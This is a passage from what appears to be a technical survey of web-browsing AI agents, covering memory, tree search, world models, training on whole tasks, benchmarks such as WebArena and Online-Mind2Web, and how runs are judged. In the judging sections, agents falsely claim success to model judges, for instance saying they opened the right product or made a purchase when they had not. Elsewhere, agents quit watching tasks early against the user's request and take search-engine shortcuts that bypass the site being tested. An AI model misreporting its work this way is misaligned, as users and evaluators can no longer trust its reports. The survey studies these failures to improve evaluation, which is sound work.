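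Without the memory, success on 165 WebArena tasks fell from 58.8% to 51.2%. It fell on the shopping, GitLab and content-management sites, stayed the same on the Reddit copy, and rose slightly on the map site. The memory added almost nothing to the cost of each task, but exploring a site takes time and the results can go out of date. Exploring is also risky on a real account, since a program that clicks every new button may click "Delete" or "Subscribe".

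### Fixed routines and smaller decisions

A routine for filling in a form or choosing from a menu removes decisions that the agent could get wrong. As the previous section reported, removing these routines from Hwang and colleagues' harness lowered the agent's score by 9.7 points. The average task also grew from 7.2 steps to 9.9, and total token use rose by 38%, because the agent had to study the page again after every small action. But a routine can itself cause errors when a control behaves in a way the routine's developer did not expect.

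Their largest gain came from the harness's method of reading pages, described earlier, in which the model opens only the sections it needs. The model then condenses what it found into one paragraph, which is also added to the history. When the researchers replaced this process with a single prompt containing the whole accessibility tree, the success rate fell by 17.6 points to 41.2%.

The drawback of the full system is that it makes more model calls. The published token counts imply roughly 150 short calls per task, compared with about 25 much longer ones for the single prompt. The full system used about 30% more tokens in total, and it may be slow if the calls have to run one after another.

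### Searching over alternative paths

An agent that can return to an earlier page can try several actions and keep the best. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, were the first to show that this improves language-model agents on realistic web tasks. Their method keeps a queue of page states to examine and repeats four steps:

1. Take the most promising state from the queue.
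2. Ask GPT-4o 20 times whether this state completes the task (1 point), is on the way to completing it (0.5) or is a failure (0), and average the answers.
3. Stop if the score is high enough or the search has examined 20 states, and go to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, sample 20 replies from the agent, carry out each of the five most common actions, and add the resulting states to the queue.

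Search raised the GPT-4o agent's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. The gain depended heavily on how states were scored. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% with search and one judgement per state, and 37.0% with search and 20 judgements per state. It completed 43.5% when the researchers supplied the true outcome of each state, so better scoring could have improved the method further.

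The search required up to 20 times as many model calls. Later work used search more efficiently. *WebOperator* (2025) reports 54.6% on WebArena, also with GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps. Hwang and colleagues reached 56.3% with a smaller model and no search.

The hard part of search is returning to an earlier state. The browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole simulated site and replayed the actions that led to the state they wanted. An agent can't reset a live site, because the site's data is on the company's servers. If one branch of the search placed an order, the order still exists when the agent tries the next branch. Replaying the actions could place it again, and the room or ticket the agent saw the first time may no longer be available. Search on live sites therefore has to be limited to actions that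 are safe to repeat. Koh and colleagues suggest using a classifier to block the others, which a later section covers.

Restoring an agent to an exact earlier state, where possible, can help it recover from failure. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gave an agent five more attempts at OSWorld tasks it had failed, and the attempts succeeded more often when the agent resumed from an earlier point in the run than when it started over. But restoring a state does not correct a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

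### Predicting the page before acting

A web world model is a language model that predicts how a page will change after an action. The agent can use it to compare actions without carrying them out, which avoids the problem of going back. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, use one to catch mistakes before they reach the browser:

1. The agent proposes several actions. If a first check finds the situation difficult, the world model offers advice beforehand.
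2. The world model describes the page that each action would probably produce.
3. A judge model gives each predicted page a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
4. If the best score reaches a threshold, the harness carries out that action.
5. If not, the agent reads the judge's explanations and proposes new actions.

When the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds, the harness carries out the best-scoring action, even if the judge still gives it a low score. The method can therefore improve an agent's choices, but it does not prevent dangerous actions.

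The gains were small. The agent completed 24.5% of 233 VisualWebArena tasks, about four tasks more than either an agent that acted directly or WebDreamer, an earlier method that predicts outcomes but cannot request new proposals. Both of those completed 22.7%. On the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the agent scored 16.0%, compared with 12.7% for the agent that acted directly and 14.7% for WebDreamer.

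Shen and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time on 56 tasks. Prediction alone raised the success rate from 30.4% to 32.1%, adding requests for new proposals raised it to 33.9%, and adding the world model's advice raised it to 35.7%. Each increase is only one more completed task, so the test can't show which part helped. A version that started with only one proposed action also scored 35.7%, which suggests that developers could save some of the cost.

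This method requires many extra model calls. With three proposed actions, one round needs three predictions and three judgements in addition to the proposals, and a second round needs more. Shen and colleagues used a general-purpose model that was not specially trained to predict web pages, and they note that its predictions can be wrong. A wrong prediction may cause the harness to reject a good action.

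### Training on whole tasks

The reinforcement learning described earlier rewarded single clicks. Developers can apply the same approach to whole tasks. The usual reward, given only at the end, is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not.

Such a reward provides little information on long tasks. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail in about two out of three cases. The agent then learns nothing from comparing the attempts, as with a group of clicks that all miss. Even when a run succeeds, the reward does not show which of its 40 steps mattered. One remedy is to choose tasks that suit the agent's current ability. WebRL, an earlier training method, does this by generating new tasks as the agent improves. Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding each requirement a run meets, so meeting three of six would earn half the reward, but they have not yet trained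 an agent this way.

The agent also needs websites to train on. Yang and colleagues showed that an agent can be trained on live ones. But an agent makes many mistakes while learning by trial and error, and Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *DynaWeb* that on live sites these may include unwanted purchases, changed accounts and submitted forms. Live pages also change between attempts and sometimes fail to load, so an agent may act correctly and still receive no reward. Mistakes on simulated sites, such as the WebArena copies or Fan and colleagues' ten synthetic websites, do no real harm, and the sites can be reset. But someone has to build them, and they offer less variety than the real web.

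### DynaWeb: practising on imagined pages

Ding and colleagues replaced the practice site with a world model. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained it on recorded steps from real and simulated websites. Each example contained a page's accessibility tree, an action, and a description of what changed. A copy of the same model without this training wrote the description after it was given the pages from before and after the action. Most actions change only part of a page, so learning to predict the changes is more useful than learning to reproduce the whole next page. Once trained, the world model predicts the changes and applies them to the current tree.

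The agent, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations, practised in this imagined browser:

1. Training began from a page somewhere in a recorded run, which could be near the start or the end of a task.
2. The agent chose an action and the world model produced the next page, for up to five steps.
3. A model judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 0 or 1.
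4. Training strengthened the actions in runs that scored better than others in their group.

Ding and colleagues replaced half of the imagined runs with real demonstrations. The finished DynaWeb agent completed 31.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 26.7% for WebRL and 15.8% for the agent trained only on demonstrations. An agent of the same size that used a world model to look ahead during the task completed 22.4%. Unlike looking ahead, DynaWeb needs the predictions only in training, so the finished agent runs at normal speed.

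Further tests showed which choices mattered:

- With an untrained gpt-oss-120b as the world model, success fell from 31.0% to 20.9% on WebArena and from 35.4% to 28.6% on WebVoyager.
- Imagined runs of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones taught too little, and longer ones contained too many mistaken pages.
- Agents that practised only on imagined pages did worse than the agent trained on demonstrations. Making about 40% of the runs real produced a clear improvement, and adding more real runs helped little.

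The calculation at the start of this section helps explain the limit on length. The world model's predictions matched the recorded change for 97% of actions that altered part of a page. About 36% of actions opened a substantially different page, and 12% of the predictions for these were completely wrong. Overall, the world model makes an error in roughly 6% of steps. If the errors are independent, 28% of five-step runs and nearly half of ten-step runs contain at least one. The agent would then learn from websites that don't behave like real ones. This world model is still far from being able to predict 40-step tasks reliably.

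### Tasks that require waiting

Some tasks take a long time because the agent must wait for something to happen, as when one of OpenAI's Dots watches for a suitable apartment. Acting more often doesn't help, and each unnecessary look at the page costs money. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks on ten imitation websites. In one, the agent watches a jobs page and applies if a new post mentions the software Kubernetes. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it keeps watching until the end.

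The researchers compared two tools. The first, sleep, pauses the agent for however many seconds the model chooses. The second, wait_for, takes a description of the event to wait for and a time limit. It copies the page's text once a second and compares it with the original. It calls a model to check whether the event has happened only when new text appears. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4.

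| | Up to 10 minutes: sleep | Up to 10 minutes: wait_for | Up to 40 minutes: sleep | Up to 40 minutes: wait_for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median delay after the event | 42 seconds | 52 seconds | 39 seconds | 55 seconds |

With sleep, the agent often paused for only five or ten seconds at a time, so its cost rose with the length of the wait. It also tended to give up. In several runs it ended the task by reporting that the event had not happened yet, although the user had asked it to keep watching. Most of its failures in the 40-minute test happened this way.

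Whether wait_for or sleep works better depends on what the agent has to watch. When the event was visible on the page, GPT-5.4 completed 92% of the ten-minute tasks with wait_for and 76% with sleep. When the agent had to keep acting, such as by opening each chat to look for an attachment, it completed 50% with wait_for and 60% with sleep. The second difference is only about four tasks, but a plausible reason for it is that wait_for cannot detect a change on a page the agent has not opened.

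## Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

A benchmark for web agents can run on recorded pages, on private copies of websites or on the live web. A recording is the same for every agent, but it can respond only to actions that someone took while making it. A copy responds to any action, and researchers can reset it before each task, but someone has to build and host it. Live websites are the ones people use, but they can change between runs.

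### Recorded pages: Mind2Web

For *Mind2Web* (2023), Deng, Gu and colleagues hired online workers to propose tasks on 137 popular websites and carry them out in a browser that recorded every step. *ScribeAgent* (2024) gives the example of booking a hotel on Airbnb. The dataset has 2,350 tasks, each with a snapshot of every page the worker visited.

At each step, the model receives a recorded page and the worker's earlier actions, and must name the next element to act on and the operation to perform. A step counts as correct only if both match the recording, and a task counts as correct only if every step is correct. Because the model continues from the worker's actions, its own mistakes don't carry over to the next step. In the original study, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right on websites included in its training data, but 5.2% of whole tasks.

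Some of those failures may have been valid routes that the worker did not take. If the worker picked a date from a calendar and the agent tries to type it, no snapshot shows what typing would have done. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded action fails the task immediately, though they accept some, but not all, equivalent elements on the same page. *ScribeAgent* reports that the test marked its agent wrong for choosing functionally identical elements nested deeper in the page and for clicking a text box before typing in it. SeeAct's much higher success rate on the live sites, reported earlier, suggests that the effect can be large.

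A Mind2Web score measures how often a model chooses the same next action as the person who demonstrated the task. The benchmark takes few resources to run, gives repeatable results, and covers many page designs, so it is useful for checking grounding during development. It does not measure whether an agent can recover from a mistake or finish a task.

### Copies of websites: WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena

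Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena* to give agents sites that respond to their actions, without the live web's unpredictable changes or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop automated visitors. They reviewed about 200 examples from their own browsing histories and built a site for each of the four main categories: a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a system for managing an online store. They also included a map and a copy of Wikipedia for extra information.

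One of WebArena's 812 tasks is "Delete the reviews from the scammer Yoke", and another asks when the user last bought shampoo. Scripted checkers inspect the site's stored data or the agent's answer, so any route to the right result counts. The best GPT-4 agent in the original study completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one", in which the site names change. An agent that can complete one version can often complete the others, so the tasks provide less evidence than 812 unrelated ones would. *WebATLAS* (2025) notes that many of the tasks cannot be completed and uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. Scores on the subset are not comparable with scores on the full set.

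*VisualWebArena* (2024) applies the same approach to 910 tasks that depend on pictures, across three sites. In tasks modelled on it, the agent receives a photograph of an item and must find it on the site, then answer a question about it or do something with it.

WorkArena tests agents on a single platform, ServiceNow, using remotely hosted copies. Drouin and colleagues defined 33 kinds of task and generated 19,912 variations of them. For example, an IT support worker might filter a list of requests to show only their own, or order a laptop for a new employee. In *WorkArena++*, Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) added 682 harder tasks and called the originals "trivial for humans". A high WorkArena score shows that an agent can use ServiceNow's lists and forms, which is more valuable to companies that run ServiceNow than to others.

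The main weakness of benchmarks that use copies of websites is their lack of variety. Each has between one and six sites, so a developer can adapt an agent to every one of them. Hwang and colleagues' agent, for instance, did better on WebArena after exploring its sites. Exploring first may be reasonable for a company's internal software, but a general-purpose agent will often meet sites it has never explored.

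### Changing one thing at a time: languages and pop-ups

With a copy of a site, researchers can change one feature and keep the rest the same. To measure the effect of language, Monjur and colleagues built six sites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal. They made five language versions of each, with the same code, underlying records and tasks, and native speakers checked the translations. The table shows the share of 450 text-based tasks that each model completed.

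| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | 74.7% | 72.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.2% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 29.3% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 6.4% |

The three commercial models at the top score within 3 points of one another in English but differ by up to 14 points in Urdu. A developer who compared only their English scores would miss that difference. All the models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so some of the gaps might narrow if they reasoned for longer.

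*GTA* found a similar pattern, but its sites and tasks differed as well as the language. The Browser Use agent completed 8.2% and 6.0% of tasks on two English-language health sites, 2.9% on a Japanese site and none on a German or an Italian one. These scores are all so low that the differences between them are small.

Monjur and colleagues also added a cookie notice and an advertisement for an app to their sites. Agents had to close both, and they failed the task if they accepted the advertisement. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell from around 80% to below 20%. GPT-6 Luna's score fell much less, and it moved from third place to first. Ordinary copies of sites have no such interruptions, so their scores may be too high for agents that handle interruptions badly, and the ranking of agents may even be wrong.

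### Live websites and how the tests decay

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) moved testing to 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub. One of its 643 tasks is to find an iPad cover on Apple's site and the nearest shop that has it for pickup. People judged the original agent successful on 59.1% of the tasks. The benchmark leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA, so its scores don't show whether an agent can use them.

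Only 22.3% of the tasks have a stable list of correct answers. The others are open-ended or depend on current information such as flight prices, so a person or a model has to judge the result. Tasks with fixed dates also expire. *RMSWeb* (2026), which describes a method of training web agents, moved the dates in flight and hotel tasks into the future and kept 588 of the 643 tasks. The 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary site needed a separate run because the site's anti-bot defences reacted to how the harness identified its browser.

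WebRetriever, a newer live benchmark described later in this section, had similar problems within months. Han used its 100 public question-answering tasks to develop WebFovea. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as measuring a gas's warming effect over 100 years instead of 20. Sixteen sites were unreachable from Han's network. Han does not give the cause, but it may have been regional blocking. If the two groups do not overlap, even a perfect agent on that network could have scored as little as 71%.

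Maintainers can replace tasks that no longer work with new ones of similar difficulty, but then scores from different years come from different tests. Han suggests storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence, which would at least show whether the agent or the answer key was out of date.

### "An Illusion of Progress?"

By early 2025, WebVoyager seemed nearly solved. Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores, lists 89.1% for Browser Use in December 2024 and 87% for OpenAI's Operator in January 2025. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined whether agents were as good as such scores suggested.

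A deliberately simple agent completed 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager. It wrote one Google query, opened a search result and looked for the answer, without operating the site any further. About half of WebVoyager therefore required almost none of the skills a web agent needs.

The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Of the 650 tasks they sampled from Mind2Web, 47% were invalid or had outdated recordings. They kept or rewrote 225 tasks from older datasets and wrote 75 new ones. One task is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. A task is easy if a person needs at most 5 steps, medium for 6 to 10 and hard for 11 or more.

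Six agents attempted all 300 tasks. Each started on the relevant website with instructions not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Browser Use scored 59 points lower than its developers had reported on WebVoyager, and Operator 26 points lower. SeeAct, from early 2024, did as well as three of the newer agents.

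Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to WebVoyager's easy tasks, its small number of sites, the shortcut through Google, and an automatic judge that often accepted invented answers. All four explanations are plausible, and the search-agent test is direct evidence for the shortcut. On 100 tasks from the new benchmark, the same simple agent completed only 22%. It completed nearly half of the easy tasks but 3% of the hard ones.

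The study does not show how much each cause contributed, because the researchers did not rerun the six agents on WebVoyager with human judges. Step limits may also have affected the ranking. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E could take at most 25 steps and Claude 3.7 at most 50, while Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and spent up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

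Some of the progress was real. Claude's score nearly doubled between versions 3.5 and 3.7, and version 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks. The harder tasks exposed more specific weaknesses. Filtering and sorting errors accounted for 57.7% of Operator's failures. It often overlooked a numerical limit or applied the wrong range.

### WebRetriever: reaching the page and getting the answer

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, aimed for much wider coverage, with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. They chose heavily visited sites in eight sectors, such as finance and healthcare, and added specialist ones. The sites are in several languages. The benchmark has three parts, which the researchers call protocols:

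- **Protocol I** asks the agent to reach the right page. One of its 1,000 tasks is to find a data science job around Boston.
- **Protocol II** also gives the agent written instructions for using the site. It has 1,000 tasks, 550 of which also appear in Protocol I.
- **Protocol III** requires an exact answer to a question. One of its 100 tasks asks which French universities rank in the top 0.2% of a 2024 world list.

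The table shows success rates according to human judges.

| Agent | Protocol I | Protocol II | Protocol III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, computer use | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16% |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11% |
| SeeAct with GPT-4o | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6% |

Gemini and Claude each scored about 8 points higher when Dong and colleagues added the written instructions to the Protocol I tasks.

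They also scored Protocol III without requiring an exact answer. By that measure, Gemini succeeded on 43% of the tasks and Claude on 34%, about twice their full scores. So in roughly half the cases where an agent reached the right page, it failed to give the right answer. It still had to pick the correct row of a table, read a chart or collect every item on a list, and one missing item made the answer wrong.

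An agent can give a correct answer without operating the website. An early version of Han's agent could jump to any web address. On 70 development tasks, it used search engines in 21 and queried the sites' data directly in 18, and 58% of its correct answers came from such shortcuts. It once answered from memory after a CAPTCHA stopped it. A correct answer from a search engine would satisfy some users, but it does not show that the agent can use a site's filters. The competition that Han entered therefore checked the agents' trajectories as well as their answers.

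### Why scores on the same 300 tasks run from 42% to 97%

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that SeeAct with GPT-5 completed 42.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Steel.dev lists a self-reported 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud, scored by the company's own judge. The two systems differ in model, harness, test date and judge, so the 55-point gap does not measure the effect of any one of these.

The leaderboard project ran the same models in two harnesses. The table combines scores from the project's paper with scores from the project's web page, *Online Mind2Web*.

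| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | 29.0% |

Changing the harness moved some scores by 10 points, up for one model and down for another. Each combination of model and harness ran only once. With 300 tasks, chance typically produces a difference of about 4 points between two runs, so the gaps for Sonnet 4 and Gemini may be due to chance.

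With SeeAct as the harness, scores vary by at least 16 points depending on the model, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. The effect looks larger on WebRetriever's Protocol III, where the leaderboard Han cites gives Claude's computer-use agent 16% with Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with the newer Opus 4.8. The harness and the websites may also have changed between those two tests. For comparison, Han's harness repairs raised a single model's score by 26 points on a different set of tasks.

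**Judge.** Yutori, which makes the Navigator agent, published scores for four agents from human judges and from WebJudge, the automatic judge that Xue and colleagues developed. Steel.dev lists both sets of scores.

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

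Changing the judge lowered three scores by 12 to 14 points and raised the fourth, which moved Claude 4.5 from last place to second. The next section covers how judges make such errors. It also helps to trace a leaderboard score to its source, because it may not come from the system's developer. The Gemini and Claude scores in the table come from a competitor's tests, and Operator's 61.3% comes from Xue and colleagues' study.

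None of these sources isolates the effect of website changes over time on scores. *RMSWeb* limits the problem by running all its models within the same period, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with last year's scores.

Browser Use scored 30.0% in early 2025 with GPT-4o and human judges, and 97.0% later as a commercial service with the company's own judge. The product has probably improved a great deal, but because the judging also changed, the two scores don't measure by how much. OpenAI reports 93.0% for GPT-5.4, although according to Steel.dev the underlying data is not public. Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 (90.5%) and TinyFish (90.0%) are easier to check because their developers published the results of all 300 tasks.

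### Which tests are saturated

A test is saturated when the best agents' scores are too high to show which agent is better. WebVoyager is now saturated. Steel.dev lists 99.2% for a harness called browser-control with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reported in June 2026, and 98.5% for an agent called Alumnium. The first score means 610 of 615 tasks, so a better model could complete at most five more. WebVoyager is still useful for small models, since a 27-billion-parameter agent from Alibaba scored only 80.6% in August.

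Online-Mind2Web is close to saturation if the companies' own judges are right. However, the highest score that Steel.dev attributes to human judges is Navigator's 78.7%, which leaves considerable room for improvement. Having humans judge the agents that now have reported scores above 90% would show whether the benchmark is nearly saturated.

WebRetriever's Protocol III is further from its limit. Opus 4.8 scores 47% on the leaderboard, and the final version of WebFovea scored 57% on the competition's hidden tasks. The hard tasks in Odysseys also left plenty of room for improvement in April. On WebArena, Hwang and colleagues reached 56.3% with a mid-sized model, well below the human score of 78%. In November, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a reproducible benchmark with multimodal tasks. The team includes researchers who worked on WorkArena and Online-Mind2Web.

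Developers can compare two versions of an agent more reliably on a copy of a website, because the site stays the same between runs, and more safely, because a wrong click deletes only test data. To estimate how an agent will perform for users, they need recent tasks on live sites like the ones those users visit, in those users' languages. They can still use a saturated benchmark, on which the best agents already score near the maximum, to check whether an update has broken something.

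### What a score report should disclose

- **The tasks.** The report should give the version of the benchmark, every task that the developers removed or edited, and the score with removed tasks counted as failures. An agent called Kura scored 87% on WebVoyager after its developers excluded 41 of the 643 tasks. On the full set, that would be about 81%. Another developer, Notte, reported 86.2% from a subset of only 30 tasks.
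- **The dates and location of the run.** Without them, a reader can't tell whether a failure came from the agent, a changed page or a blocked connection.
- **The exact model and its reasoning setting.** If several models work together, the report should name all of them.
- **The harness and its limits.** These include the number of steps, the use of search engines or direct web addresses, any exploration of the sites beforehand, and changes made for the test. One browser-control entry depended on 47 edits to its prompts.
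- **Attempts and repeat runs.** Surfer-H, which scored 92.2% on WebVoyager, could try a task up to ten times with feedback from a second model. That is a different achievement from succeeding at the first attempt. Separately, the developers should run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread.
- **The judge.** The report should identify the person, program or model that decided success, and state how often its decisions agreed with independent human judgements. Notte's 86.2% came from the agent's own claims of success, and an outside model put the figure at 79.0%.
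- **Cost and time per task.** The method of counting matters here too. In October 2026, the maintainers of *Online Mind2Web* disclosed that they had counted some model responses twice, which doubled the reported costs of the affected models.
- **The result and trajectory of every task.** With these, other people can apply their own judge, remove tasks that have since broken and compare two agents on exactly the same set.

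## Deciding whether a run succeeded and why it failed

A program, a language model or a person can decide whether a run succeeded, and the choice can change an agent's score by more than 20 points. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, across five benchmarks. They compared these labels with the results from the benchmarks' scripted checkers and from 12 model judges. The table shows the success rates on WebArena.

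| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Scripted checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The checker scored every agent too low, and the judge scored them all too high. Both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher.

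A grader's precision is the share of the runs it passed that succeeded, and its recall is the share of successful runs that it passed. Across all five benchmarks, the scripted checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they marked 44% of the successful runs as failures. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading the final accessibility tree, had a recall of 83.1% but a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed had failed.

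### Scripted checkers

For each task, the benchmark's developers write a reference answer or a condition that must hold at the end. When the agent stops, a program compares the agent's reply with the reference, checks the final web address, or looks up a record in the site's database. This takes very little computation and gives the same result every time.

The checking program fails any valid result that its developers did not foresee. One WebArena task is to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the program failed the reply because it did not exactly match "Acadia National Park".

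*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's sites but replaces its checkers. Its developers reviewed all 812 tasks, corrected faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. The agent now returns its answer in fixed fields, and the checker converts each value to a standard form before comparing it with the expected answer, so "Jan" and "January" both match in a task that asks for monthly order counts. The checker also reads a log of the browser's network requests, which shows the pages the agent loaded and the changes it submitted. With this log, researchers can score an old run again without restarting the websites.

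The new checks also catch some runs that used to pass wrongly. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives the example of an agent that had to retrieve some data but only opened the right page. The original checker passed the run because it tested only which page was open. The new one fails it because the agent must also state which type of task it performed. This rule could penalise an agent that does the task correctly but states the wrong type.

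The new version reduced false negatives (successes scored as failures) by about 11% for one baseline agent. This figure doesn't measure agreement with human graders. The "Hard" subset has grown from 137 tasks to 258, so its scores can be compared only within the same version.

Some developers correct the benchmark before testing their own agent. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes a new judging method and corrections to 71 mislabeled WebArena tasks. The corrections may well be right, but the resulting score is not comparable with scores from the original checker.

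### Model judges

A model judge receives the task and a record of the run, which may include the actions, screenshots and final answer, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can accept the Acadia answer without a rule that covers its wording.

A language model judge typically errs by accepting the agent's false claims. Lù and colleagues describe a task to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. In another task, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only added it to the basket, but the judge reported a purchase. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini flagged a run for unnecessary and possibly harmful actions, it was right only about 7% of the time.

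Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to rely less on the agent's account. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as a location and a minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. The model decides success from the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

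WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others include made-up facts in it. With OpenAI's o4-mini, its verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs by six agents. WebVoyager's judge, which takes the final answer and all the screenshots at once, matched them on 78.7% with the same model.

The choice of model also affects whether WebJudge overestimates or underestimates success. Human reviewers put Operator's success rate at 61.3%, while WebJudge put it at 58.3% with o4-mini and 71.8% with GPT-4o. WebJudge can pass a run in which the agent reached the right page but reported the wrong figure. It can also fail a good run if its second step discards the decisive screenshot. Errors in both directions could explain why WebJudge lowered three agents' scores and raised a fourth's in Yutori's comparison in the previous section.

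An agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. Browser Use completed 30% of these tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people 70% of the time. Passing a failed run and failing a successful one are different errors and need to be measured separately. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, with 140 runs on a Microsoft benchmark and 106 on Online-Mind2Web.

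| Judge | Failures wrongly passed (first set / second set) | Successes wrongly failed (first set / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Giving WebJudge a newer model made it stricter, so it accepted fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a list of criteria before examining the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. Rescoring a GPT-5 agent with this judge lowered the agent's success rate from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. The original scores were probably too high, but the new ones may be too low, since the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third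 of Fara-7B's successful runs.

### Human review

In a human review, a person replays the screenshots and actions and compares the result with the instruction. Often a second person does the same, and the two discuss any disagreement or ask a third. Reviewers can judge a run well even when the agent takes an unexpected route, but human review is slow and expensive.

People also disagree about whether a run succeeded. Two experts in Lù and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on 89.3% of a sample of WebArena runs. For phone agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports average agreement of 88.4% between pairs of graduate students. Reviewers can also miss a mistake in a long run. Rosset and colleagues' reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the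 verifier, but Rosset and colleagues also rejected 8 of 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled as successes. The two teams may have applied different standards.

Clearer tasks reduce such disagreement. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks and produced a revised set of 535. They made several changes:

- Each task names the website to use, and an agent that completes the task elsewhere fails.
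- "Book" a hotel became "find" a hotel where the task did not require a reservation.
- A script sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 days ahead, so the calendar is equally hard to use in every run.
- Reviewers receive written success criteria for each task.
- A person may solve a CAPTCHA, and the agent may retry after an external fault such as a website outage, but not after its own mistake.

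Reviewers then agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. It completed 100% of the tasks on Apple's site and 35% on Booking. Better judging does not explain the whole 18-point difference, because Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones. OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks and did not publish its judging method. Several of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which developed a competing agent, Agent-E.

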